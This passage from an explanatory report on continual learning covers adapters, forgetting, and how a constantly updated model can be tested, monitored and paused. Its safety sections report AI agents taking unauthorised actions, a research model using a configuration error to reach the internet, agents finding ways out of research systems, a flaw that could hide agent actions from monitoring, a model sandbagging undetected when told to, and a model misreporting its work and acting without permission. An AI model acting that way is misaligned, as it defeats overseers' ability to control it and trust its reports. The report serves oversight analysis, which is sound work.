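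| Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE++) | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The final column includes scenarios the model had trained on, so the first column is a better guide to how it would treat new users. Self-distillation still has a clear lead there. Like Cursor's method with hints, it uses a copy of the model with extra information as a teacher. After a failure, that information includes a statement that the user's message was an attack and that the system instructions take priority. Live users, including attackers, don't provide this statement.

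With REINFORCE++, raising the age limit on reused replies from 1 update to 25 increased final success from 31.2 to 43.9 per cent, but training collapsed at 50. Self-distillation was still improving at 50. Too high a learning rate also ruined the model within one or two groups (at most 40 scenarios). The team found good settings by running the experiment many times. A live service can't send the same users through again with a lower learning rate, so its first attempt might go much worse than these averages.

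An update took 5 to 10 seconds and a scenario took 30 to 60 seconds, so training never delayed the server. The team therefore calls the training computation "free", though it used half of the GPUs.

### Turning experience into notes, and notes into weights

CLaaS depends on a program that can grade every reply. The method in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) needs only a written record of what happened. Models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters played two grid puzzles without knowing the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban, the player must push a box onto a target.

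The model reads the transcripts of its games one at a time and adds general lessons to a growing set of notes. Training then moves the notes into the weights. If $e$ stands for the notes and $x$ for a game in progress, it reduces the divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid e \oplus x)\bigr),$$

averaged over the tokens of a reply. The teacher on the right is a frozen copy of the model with the notes in its prompt. The student on the left has no notes and writes the replies used for training. The developer needs the recorded games but no access to the users' own systems. Each round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 games, after which the improved model played again and wrote new notes.

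Most of the benefit came from summarising the transcripts. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.5 per cent of the Sokoban puzzles at first, 10.9 per cent with raw transcripts in its prompt and 18.2 per cent with notes summarising them. Training on the notes raised its score to 21.4 per cent, while training on the raw transcripts left it at 7.8 per cent. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained more from its own notes than from the larger model's. On Frozen Lake, its score rose from 7.3 to 31.1 per cent with its own notes, but only to 22.7 per cent with the larger model's.

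The puzzles are tiny, however. Frozen Lake has nine squares, two of them holes. If the player always starts in one corner and the goal is in the opposite one, as in the game's original instructions, only 21 maps are possible. The 128 test maps would then have to include duplicates, and would probably repeat training maps too.

### Low-rank adapters

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A low-rank adapter leaves such a matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

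$$W + sAB.$$

If $W$ is $H \times D$, then $A$ is $H \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times D$. The scale $s$ is fixed, so training adjusts $r(H+D)$ numbers instead of $HD$. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix and the rank CLaaS uses, $r = 32$, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6 per cent as many.

An adapter of this rank across all of Qwen3-8B's layers has about 87 million weights, roughly 1 per cent of the model. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 175 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model. At the 16 bytes per trained parameter assumed earlier, training the whole model would need about 130 gigabytes, more than one H100 can hold. The adapter needs only 1.4 gigabytes for training, so CLaaS can use a single training GPU.

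An update is just as easy to reverse. The original weights never change, so the server can remove the adapter to restore the original model exactly, or load an earlier adapter. A year of five-hour cycles would produce 1,752 adapters, totalling about 300 gigabytes. As with a full update, a developer would still have to restore the optimiser and deal with the contaminated data.

An adapter limits what the model can learn, because the product $AB$ can change a matrix in at most $r$ independent directions, here 32 out of 4,096. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, describes the trade-off in its title. An adapter may well be enough to make a model follow rules more strictly, but it may be less suited to adding a year's worth of new knowledge. A developer could periodically merge the adapter into the base model and start another, but after a few merges the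 developer would again need full checkpoints to undo anything.

### One adapter for everyone, or one each

If all users share one adapter, the developer can add it to the main weights before serving, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that replies then take no longer than they would without the adapter. Personal adapters add work for the server because it has to apply different ones within the same batch.

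*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 256 simultaneous requests. When the number of adapters in the batch rose from 8 to 128, the time per generation step rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds on a 3-billion-parameter model and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter one, so the same GPU would produce less than half as many tokens per second. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found hardly any slowdown with only three adapters on Qwen3-8B.

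Better software recovers some of the loss. The LoRazor team found that its serving program set aside work for all 256 requests for every adapter, even when few of them used it. Removing much of this waste cut the adapters' share of the time by 28 per cent at 128 adapters. The full system, which also stops applying an adapter partway through a reply, served up to three times as many requests, with an average relative loss of 2.9 per cent in accuracy. The accuracy loss varied by task, which matters if the adapter contains what the model has learned from its user. Across several servers, *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) placed up to 200 adapters by size and popularity, and needed half as many GPUs as an earlier system.

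Personal adapters also reduce the savings from caching. The cached results for a shared manual depend on the weights that processed it, so users with different adapters ordinarily can't share them. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) proposes a type of adapter that can reuse the base model's cached results.

Giving each user a full copy of the weights would be far less efficient. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous conversations to use its hardware well, and that one person with a private copy might use the hardware over 100 times less efficiently. A large company could have enough traffic to use its own copy efficiently, but very few other users could.

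### Catastrophic forgetting

A network that trains on a new task often gets worse at an old one, because both use the same weights. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradients of the model's loss on the two tasks. A small training step on the new task, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the old loss by about

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

The old skill also improves if the gradients point in similar directions, but it declines if they point in opposite directions. The new data don't show this decline. CodeBot could learn from Python programmers for a week and get worse at SQL without any of that week's users noticing.

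Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two on a 3-billion-parameter model learning to answer science questions. With supervised fine-tuning, the model learned the new task faster but lost more of its earlier abilities. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found the same difference in robot-control models that learned several tasks in a row, and offers an explanation. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every example answer, however unlikely the model was to produce it. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produced, so it tends to change the model's behavior less.

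This explanation implies that the source of the answers matters more than the reward, and Dong and colleagues' experiment supports it. Without any reward, training on the student's own replies kept the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, close to its starting level, while training on replies from the teacher that had the notes steadily lowered it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) also cites work in which nearly on-policy examples reduced forgetting under supervised training. A live loop therefore has some protection against forgetting while its data are fresh, but loses part of it by reusing old replies, as CLaaS does.

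A model can also lose what it learns through its prompt, without any change to its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested ways to teach Qwen3-8B tool use, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 examples of each. A method that only rewrote the prompt gained almost 40 per cent on finance but lost nearly all of that gain after biology. A form of self-distillation was the only method to finish at or above its starting level on all three tasks. But distillation was poor at replacing facts that had changed in Wikipedia, and ordinary reinforcement learning did better. A method that preserves old knowledge well may also preserve outdated facts.

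Jupiter-N is a model built on the open Nemotron 3 Super. To limit forgetting, its developers mixed the new material with original training data and fresh answers from the unmodified model, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026). A low learning rate also helps somewhat, according to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), but it slows learning.

None of these experiments comes close to a year of updates. CLaaS measured forgetting over five groups of the same kind of scenario, and didn't test whether the model could still do mathematics. A loss of 0.01 points per cycle would be too small to detect in any single test, but over 1,752 cycles it would add up to about 17.5 points.

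### Which feedback deserves a lasting change

A developer can also reduce the damage by training on less of what users say. Li and colleagues give a test for sorting the separate points in a user's feedback. Let $V(x)$ be the set of fully satisfactory answers to a request $x$, and $V(x;c)$ the subset that also satisfies a user's later point $c$. If the two sets are the same, every good answer must satisfy the point, and the model should change its default behaviour. If only some good answers satisfy it, the change should depend on the context. If the point doesn't describe a clear and compatible property of the answer, the model shouldn't learn from it.

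Suppose a programmer asks CodeBot for a function that sorts names, then replies to the result. The reply "It crashes on an empty list" should change CodeBot's default behavior. "Shorter variable names, please" expresses one of several acceptable preferences. "Now write the documentation" is a new request and gives no feedback on the function.

When Qwen3-8B applied this test to 15,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, only 19.4 per cent of the points justified a change to the default. Another 42.9 per cent applied in some contexts, and 37.7 per cent offered nothing to learn. A separate model rated 50.4 per cent of the first feedback on each task as relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, compared with 97.0 per cent for simulated users. Matching the two sets by type of task barely narrowed the gap, so results from simulated users probably make live learning look easier than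 it is.

The trained system first writes an answer with the adapter for general corrections. The second adapter then leaves the answer alone or suggests a change. With real feedback, a 14-billion-parameter model gained 3.8 points on IFEval and lost only 0.1 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without training examples of when to leave an answer alone, the IFEval score was about 8 points lower than before any training.

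The method relies on the model's judgement to sort feedback, so a user who confidently replaces the correct date of a treaty with a wrong one could change the default for everyone.

### The case for changing the weights

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the most valuable training data appear only after deployment. These data show how a particular organisation works, what its staff use the model for and which mistakes the model makes there. A simulator can't reproduce such facts if its designer doesn't know them. Patel also thinks that what a model learns in one session is wasted if it never reaches the weights.

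Patel describes, then disputes, the opposing view that a long enough context makes weight updates unnecessary. On this view, if an employee needs six months to become useful, a developer could put those six months of experience into the prompt. Learning in context also lets the next request use what the last one revealed, keeps one customer's information out of everyone else's model, and lets an operator delete a mistaken note. The investment firm a16z favours weight updates, but its *Why We Need Continual Learning* concedes that there is "a compelling argument" that learning in context will keep winning.

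Patel's main objection is the amount of memory that context requires. He notes that Llama 3 70B stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. At 70,000 tokens a day, 125 working days of sessions would take up 2.8 terabytes for one user, which is the entire memory of 35 H100s. Many newer models store much less per token, and keeping a page of notes instead of a full transcript would reduce the memory further. But Patel doubts that notes are enough for skills. He compares them to the written advice that saxophone students might leave for one another if each could try the instrument only once, and argues that no amount of advice would enable the last student to play.

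But he also concedes that weight updates have a serious weakness. They need so much data that successful systems, such as Cursor's Tab, teach the model the same thing from millions of users. With current methods, one person's session isn't enough. CLaaS suggests that he may be a little too pessimistic, since 100 scenarios were enough to teach a model one narrow habit. But that result doesn't show that a model could learn how a whole company works from so little data.

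### Context against weights

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly. The team gave Qwen3.5-9B 109 tasks across four environments, in five orders. Tasks in the same environment shared something worth learning, such as the layout of a database. The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and the team scored them before the agent could learn from them. Context adaptation kept earlier attempts in the prompt, while weight adaptation trained an adapter. The table gives average success rates, using the best overall context policy for context adaptation.

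| What changes | Code repository | Everyday apps | Simulated laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights, by self-distillation | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights, by reinforcement learning | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and reinforcement learning | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

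Context alone added 20.6 points and reinforcement learning alone added 8.2. Adding reinforcement learning to context gained another 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. It improved 13 or 14 of the 20 task sequences, and if it had no effect, at least 13 would still improve about one time in eight. With a different rule for what to keep in the prompt, adding reinforcement learning gained 6.3 points and improved every sequence, so the benefit is probably real but depends on how the developer manages the context.

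The agent also learned different things from the two approaches. With earlier attempts in its prompt, it stopped looking up what it had already seen, but it also skipped checks it still needed. One task was to split a 119-dollar bill equally among four people. In an attempt with context alone, the agent requested 31.25 dollars from each roommate and submitted this without checking. In an attempt that also used trained weights, it calculated 29.75 dollars and read back the requests before submitting. This gives some support to Patel's distinction between notes and skills, although Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that the checks caused the higher scores.

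CLaaS found the opposite: training the weights worked far better than supplying past records in context, and self-distillation worked best of all. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. A database's layout stays the same from day to day, so an old transcript is directly useful. In CLaaS, each scenario brought a new combination of rules, and the old records were largely hostile messages. The model needed to learn a general habit of obeying the system prompt, which is better learned through the weights than through context.

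The comparison supports Patel's claim that experience in deployment is valuable, since success nearly doubled, but not his claim that the experience has to reach the weights. The setting favoured weight updates, because reinforcement learning could compare 16 attempts at the same task, which live users don't provide. However, no sequence had more than 44 tasks, and Patel is concerned with months of work, which would fill the prompt. On the database tasks, the longest sequence, trained weights already performed as well as context. For a service today, context is the better place for facts about one customer, and weights are worth updating for habits that many customers need.

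### How far the prototypes are from a frontier service

Researchers outside the large companies rarely have enough users to study live learning. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) acknowledges this and describes rebuilding Cursor's Tab loop with open software, using an AI judge in place of programmers. The score of a small completion model rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. The same kind of judge supplied the final score, so the test couldn't show whether the model had learned to write better code or only to get higher scores from the judge.

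| System | Largest model trained | Experience | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CLaaS* | 8 billion parameters | 100 scenarios, or 50 to 100 minutes of interaction | A program |
| Dong and colleagues | 8 billion | Up to 6,400 games a round, for two or three rounds | Text from the game |
| Li and colleagues, user feedback | 14 billion | 15,000 logged messages | Real users, of other models |
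| Mirtaheri and colleagues | 9 billion | 21 to 44 tasks per environment | Automatic graders |
| RLinf | 1.5 billion | 3,000 code samples | An AI judge |

Composer 2.5 has about 75 times as many parameters as the largest of these models and 130 times as many as the one in CLaaS. It differs less in computation per token, because it uses 32 billion parameters at a time, only four times as many as Qwen3-8B. The difference in users is much larger. None of the five systems learned from people who were using it at the time, while Tab receives more requests in a tenth of a second than CLaaS handled in its whole experiment. The difference in duration may matter most. Dong and colleagues' models went through only two or three rounds. Mirtaheri and colleagues' longest sequence had 44 tasks, which would last about nine days if each task counted as one five-hour cycle.

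It is unclear whether forgetting would be better or worse at frontier scale. *CLaaS* cites work by Luo and colleagues in which larger language models forgot more, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* describes evidence that longer pre-training also increases forgetting. But *Simple Recipe Works* credits large pre-trained models with part of the resistance to forgetting that it found in robots.

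## Testing a model that keeps changing

A loop that releases a checkpoint every five hours produces 1,752 of them a year. Testing a frontier release takes much longer than five hours. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI then slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In those 27 days, a five-hour loop would have released about 130 checkpoints.

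### The tests behind one release

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes dozens of tests. OpenAI ran most of them itself, usually without the filters and monitors that protect the model in service. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested a checkpoint with safeguards switched on. The table compares some of the failure rates with those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

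| Failure | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying hostile instructions hidden in outside material, within 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Trying to get round a second model that had blocked a command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or an access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted shortcut during a very hard hacking exercise | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
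| Causing harm in a simulated workplace, with the usual instructions to ask first | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI wrote the tests of blocked commands and warnings after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have learned the answers. A model in a live loop never finishes training, so it will keep training after any test is written. The test stays fair only if the developer keeps it out of the training data.

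Some of the other tests would be especially hard to keep out of the training data, because OpenAI builds them from production traffic. One uses ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error, and those conversations would also be among the most useful for a live loop to train on. A developer could set aside 1 per cent of accounts for testing and never train on their data. Excluding that data would matter little, since a loop of Composer's size needs only a small fraction of a large service's traffic.

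Testers also need time to check their own work. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. A loop that released a checkpoint every five hours would have released 91 more between Astra's release and that correction. The scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch, so results can go out of date even under periodic refresh.

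### How an evaluation expires

An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the problem for a government institute that tests model M and reports on it. If the model keeps learning after deployment, users soon have M′, then M″. In one of the essay's hypothetical examples, CodeBot helps security researchers with legitimate work and gradually learns more about breaking into computers. The original finding that it had little such ability is then wrong, although nobody intended the change.

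In another example, users object when CodeBot refuses a request, and most turn out to have a good reason. CodeBot learns that objections usually come from honest people and refuses less often.

Rewards based on users' satisfaction would make this worse. Professional testers and criminals are both pleased when CodeBot helps them break into a system and annoyed when it refuses. Such rewards would therefore train the model to help, whatever proportion of these users are criminals, and only a separate safety reward can teach it to refuse.

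The Oxford essay also suggests that a model could learn to recognise tests and behave more carefully during them. Astra already has a related ability. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. This result doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted.

The essay's argument applies most directly to online learning in the strict sense. In short-cycle retraining, testers could examine each checkpoint thoroughly, but the developer would replace it long before they finished.

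### What updates have done to safety

The Oxford examples are hypothetical, but fine-tuning that looked harmless has weakened safety behaviour in practice, as Chan warns. Chan also mentions that the researcher Jack Morris turned gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, back into something like a raw pre-trained model by training it on a small collection of web text. This shows that a small amount of training can undo a model's assistant behaviour, but because Morris did it on purpose, it doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

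In a larger example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI found the decline in internal tests before release.

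Safety can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it is harder to monitor, partly because it is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. A developer that tracked a single safety score could easily miss such a change.

Each of these changes came from a fine-tuning run or a new release. They don't show how much safety behaviour changes in one five-hour update, or whether the changes from a thousand such updates would cancel out.

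### Is continual testing too expensive?

Chan argues that current evaluation methods cost too much to run continually. One of OpenAI's tests of Astra allows a rough check of this claim. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 of OpenAI employees' coding tasks and looked for misbehaviour. If each simulation cost 52 cents, like the agent session in the earlier example, the test would cost about $28,000. Repeating it for every checkpoint would cost $49 million a year, nine times the cost of the training computation in a loop of Composer's size (our calculation).

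That would be far too much for a small company, but a laboratory that spends billions on compute could afford it and could run the tasks in parallel to save time. For the largest laboratories, Chan's objection is therefore weaker for automated tests than for work that needs people, such as having experts talk with the model and inventing new tests.

That human work matters because automated tests detect only failures that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited staff trial of a model trained for very long tasks. The staff saw failures that the existing evaluations had missed and would still have missed if run every five hours. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole task histories before it restored limited access.

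### Quick tests for every checkpoint

A developer can instead test in tiers, starting with a short automated suite for every checkpoint, as Cursor does. This suite should catch sudden, obvious damage, like broken tool calls or a large drop in refusals.

Smaller losses are harder to detect, especially in a model that rarely fails. In OpenAI's automated test of hidden instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 per cent of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79 per cent. A developer would need about 600 attacks per checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of Sol's failure rate, and about 11,000 for Astra's.

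Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Suppose the developer tracks 100 scores per checkpoint and raises an alarm when any of them falls by three standard deviations. Chance alone would cause about 240 alarms a year. If the developer reran each suspicious test on both checkpoints with new questions, and acted only if the fall appeared again, false alarms would drop to about one every three years. But waiting for the rerun might leave a real fault in service a little longer.

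Chan warns that a model might adapt to evaluations that a developer repeats. If test questions pass through the public service, they end up in the logs and then in the training data, unless the developer labels and removes them. A subtler problem is that choosing a model by its score inflates that score. If the developer trains ten equally good candidates and releases the one with the best score, luck alone will put that score about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average.

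Chan lists metamorphic testing among the methods that might still work. It checks whether an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, CodeBot might recommend a different library next year, but its recommendation shouldn't depend on the programmer's name. These tests don't need a fixed answer key, so they suit a model whose knowledge keeps changing. But they would miss a fault that affected both versions of the question equally.

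### How small changes add up

Suppose CodeBot refuses 95 per cent of 2,000 dangerous test requests, and each update lowers the true rate by 0.05 percentage points. The difference between two checkpoints' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off only when the score falls by 2.1 points. If the developer compares each checkpoint only with the previous one, the alarm will almost never go off. If the developer compares each checkpoint with a fixed, earlier one, the decline reaches 2.1 points after 42 updates, or just under nine days.

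In general, if each update changes a score by $\delta$, then after $k$ updates the total change is

$$k\delta \text{ if all changes go the same way,} \qquad \text{but typically } \sqrt{k}\,\delta \text{ if their directions are random.}$$

If each update shifts a score by $\delta = 0.05$ points, a month of 144 updates shifts it by 7.2 points when every change goes in the same direction, but typically by only about 0.6 points when the directions are random. Random changes may therefore be tolerable where a steady trend isn't, and a faulty reward tends to produce a steady trend.

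The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, which would limit how far a deployed model can move from the version that testers evaluated and trigger a new evaluation when the model exceeds that limit. The fixed checkpoint in the example works this way. Some limits should always refer to the original model instead of being reset after each audit. If each monthly audit accepted a further two-point fall, the refusal rate could drop by 24 points in a year.

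It also matters what the developer measures. An obvious choice is the average KL divergence between the output probabilities of the audited weights $\theta_a$ and the current weights $\theta_t$ on $n$ test requests:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\theta_a}(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x_i)\bigr).$$

This average can hide a dangerous change. Suppose that for one request in 10,000, CodeBot's chance of refusing falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent. That adds about 0.00045 to $D$. If CodeBot instead starts 80 per cent of all its replies with a greeting, up from 50 per cent, $D$ rises by 0.22, about 500 times as much. A limit on $D$ loose enough to allow the greeting would also allow the lost refusals, so dangerous requests need a separate limit.

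The Oxford essay also suggests looking inside the model. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, software could check those features after every batch of updates, perhaps before the model's behaviour changed. The essay says the tools for this don't exist yet, and current methods assume a model that doesn't change.

### Monitoring and full audits

Monitoring the live service can catch some of what tests miss. OpenAI's system for research starts with small classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token, and passes suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute it monitors. At the favourable rate used earlier, training on 1 per cent of a service's traffic adds 0.75 per cent to the serving bill, so monitoring all the traffic could cost about 27 times as much as the updates.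 But a frozen model needs monitoring too, and OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's public tool use. A live loop would also require regular checks of the classifiers, because each update can change the internal activity they read.

A full audit adds expert and outside testers, who can find new kinds of failure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers' policies typically call for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. When a model trains continually on production traffic, these three stages happen at once, so the developer needs another way to decide when an audit is due.

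OpenAI's original safety policy called for new tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. That rule works badly for continual training. If a developer had pre-trained its model on 15 trillion tokens and each cycle added 5 billion, training compute would take 3,000 cycles, or about 20 months, to double. Better algorithms also count towards effective compute and would shorten this somewhat, but the model's behaviour could still change a great deal before the first required retest.

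Suppose instead that an audit starts every $I$ days and takes $A$ days. A fault that appears at a random time, and that only the audit can find, stays in service for an average of

$$\frac{I}{2} + A$$

days. Monthly audits lasting three weeks would give 36 days, or more than 170 checkpoints. A drift alarm can shorten the wait for the next audit, but doesn't make the audit any faster. The developer could avoid the exposure by serving only audited checkpoints, but it would then be back to periodic refresh.

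| Tier | When | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick tests | Every checkpoint | Sudden damage and known attacks | Rare failures, slow decline and new kinds of failure |
| Drift limits | Every checkpoint, compared with older ones | Slow decline in whatever the developer measures | Changes confined to rare or untested requests |
| Live monitoring | All the time | Suspicious actions in real use | Behaviour that the monitor doesn't recognise, or that the model hides |
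| Full audit | Monthly, or when drift passes a limit | New kinds of failure that experts can find | Faults that appear after the audited checkpoint |

One compromise would be to restrict what unaudited checkpoints can do. The newest CodeBot could suggest code but have no access to the internet or a customer's servers, and the last audited version could handle work that needs them. That would limit the damage from a bad update, but CodeBot would learn much less about the longer tasks that customers may value most.

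### Training pauses in 2026

Safety problems interrupted training several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions on the internet during a security test. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

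Anthropic had similar trouble with agents in its test environments. It also temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It had previously said that it wouldn't need to pause if developers followed its safety guardrails, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026).

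On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of its research systems and found several ways to do it. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses before training resumed.

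More problems became public in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. Anthropic then disclosed in its IPO filing that it had delayed pre-training of a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). This delay seems to be separate from the later postponement to January.

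A training loop with a five-hour cycle would miss 53 cycles during an 11-day pause and 67 during a two-week pause. The last good checkpoint could keep serving customers, so the product would not have to go offline. Conversations with that checkpoint would remain on-policy, so the developer could use them when training resumed. In these respects, a live loop is easier to pause than a large run with a release date.

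However, OpenAI's September pause also covered evaluations and internal use, because the danger came from what the models did while running. In a live loop, the rollouts are customers' sessions, so if the current checkpoint itself were dangerous, the developer would have to withdraw it and serve an older one.

OpenAI's current rules would be harder to fit around a live training loop than the pauses would. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI relies on isolation most heavily during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. It then requires one safety review before staff can use the model for practical work and another before the public can use it.

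A live loop gets its training data from the public stage, where agents may need the internet. Under these rules, each new checkpoint would have to pass both reviews, and the loop allows five hours for everything. The developer could argue that the weights being updated are in an isolated cluster and that the checkpoint serving customers has already passed its reviews, but the requirement would still apply to each new checkpoint.

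### What a stoppable loop requires

The developer first needs a way to stop the model without relying on each training job to have its own off switch. OpenAI built one into the systems that run its models, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. It can halt further output from research jobs within 35 seconds of a stop order. If CodeBot received a million requests an hour, about 10,000 would arrive in that time.

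OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that it's a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. In that hour, CodeBot would receive a million requests, and the loop would have a one-in-five chance of releasing another checkpoint. An open alert should therefore block new releases automatically.

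In its September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, and OpenAI regards full safety cases as a goal it hasn't reached yet. It also proposes that the affected run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

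The guidelines also require a lot of human work. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds that block training.

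Nobody could do all this 1,752 times a year. A workable safety case would have to cover the loop itself, including its reward, data rules, drift limits and stop controls, and would be valid only while those stayed the same. Cursor, for example, would have needed a new review when it changed Composer's reward to stop needless questions. The guidelines already call for a plan to pause all affected runs if someone finds a problem that undermines a safety case.

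The developer also has to know where a bad checkpoint's output has gone. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants its training process to make it easy to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or scoring answers. In a live loop, a rollback already involves sorting out the bad checkpoint's replies, and the developer would also have to find any reward model that learned from its judgements. Stopping the model takes seconds, but this search could take much longer, and training can't safely resume until it is finished.

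### When an update counts as a new model

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act. The California law, passed in 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. It leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial.

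A five-hour update probably uses too little computation to qualify. One cycle at Composer's size uses about $10^{21}$ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the law's $10^{26}$ threshold for a frontier model. Behaviour is a better test, but it raises the same problem as drift limits. If a developer compared each checkpoint only with the previous one, it might never have to publish a report, even if the model changed completely over a year.

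New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has yet tested how it applies to a stream of small updates.

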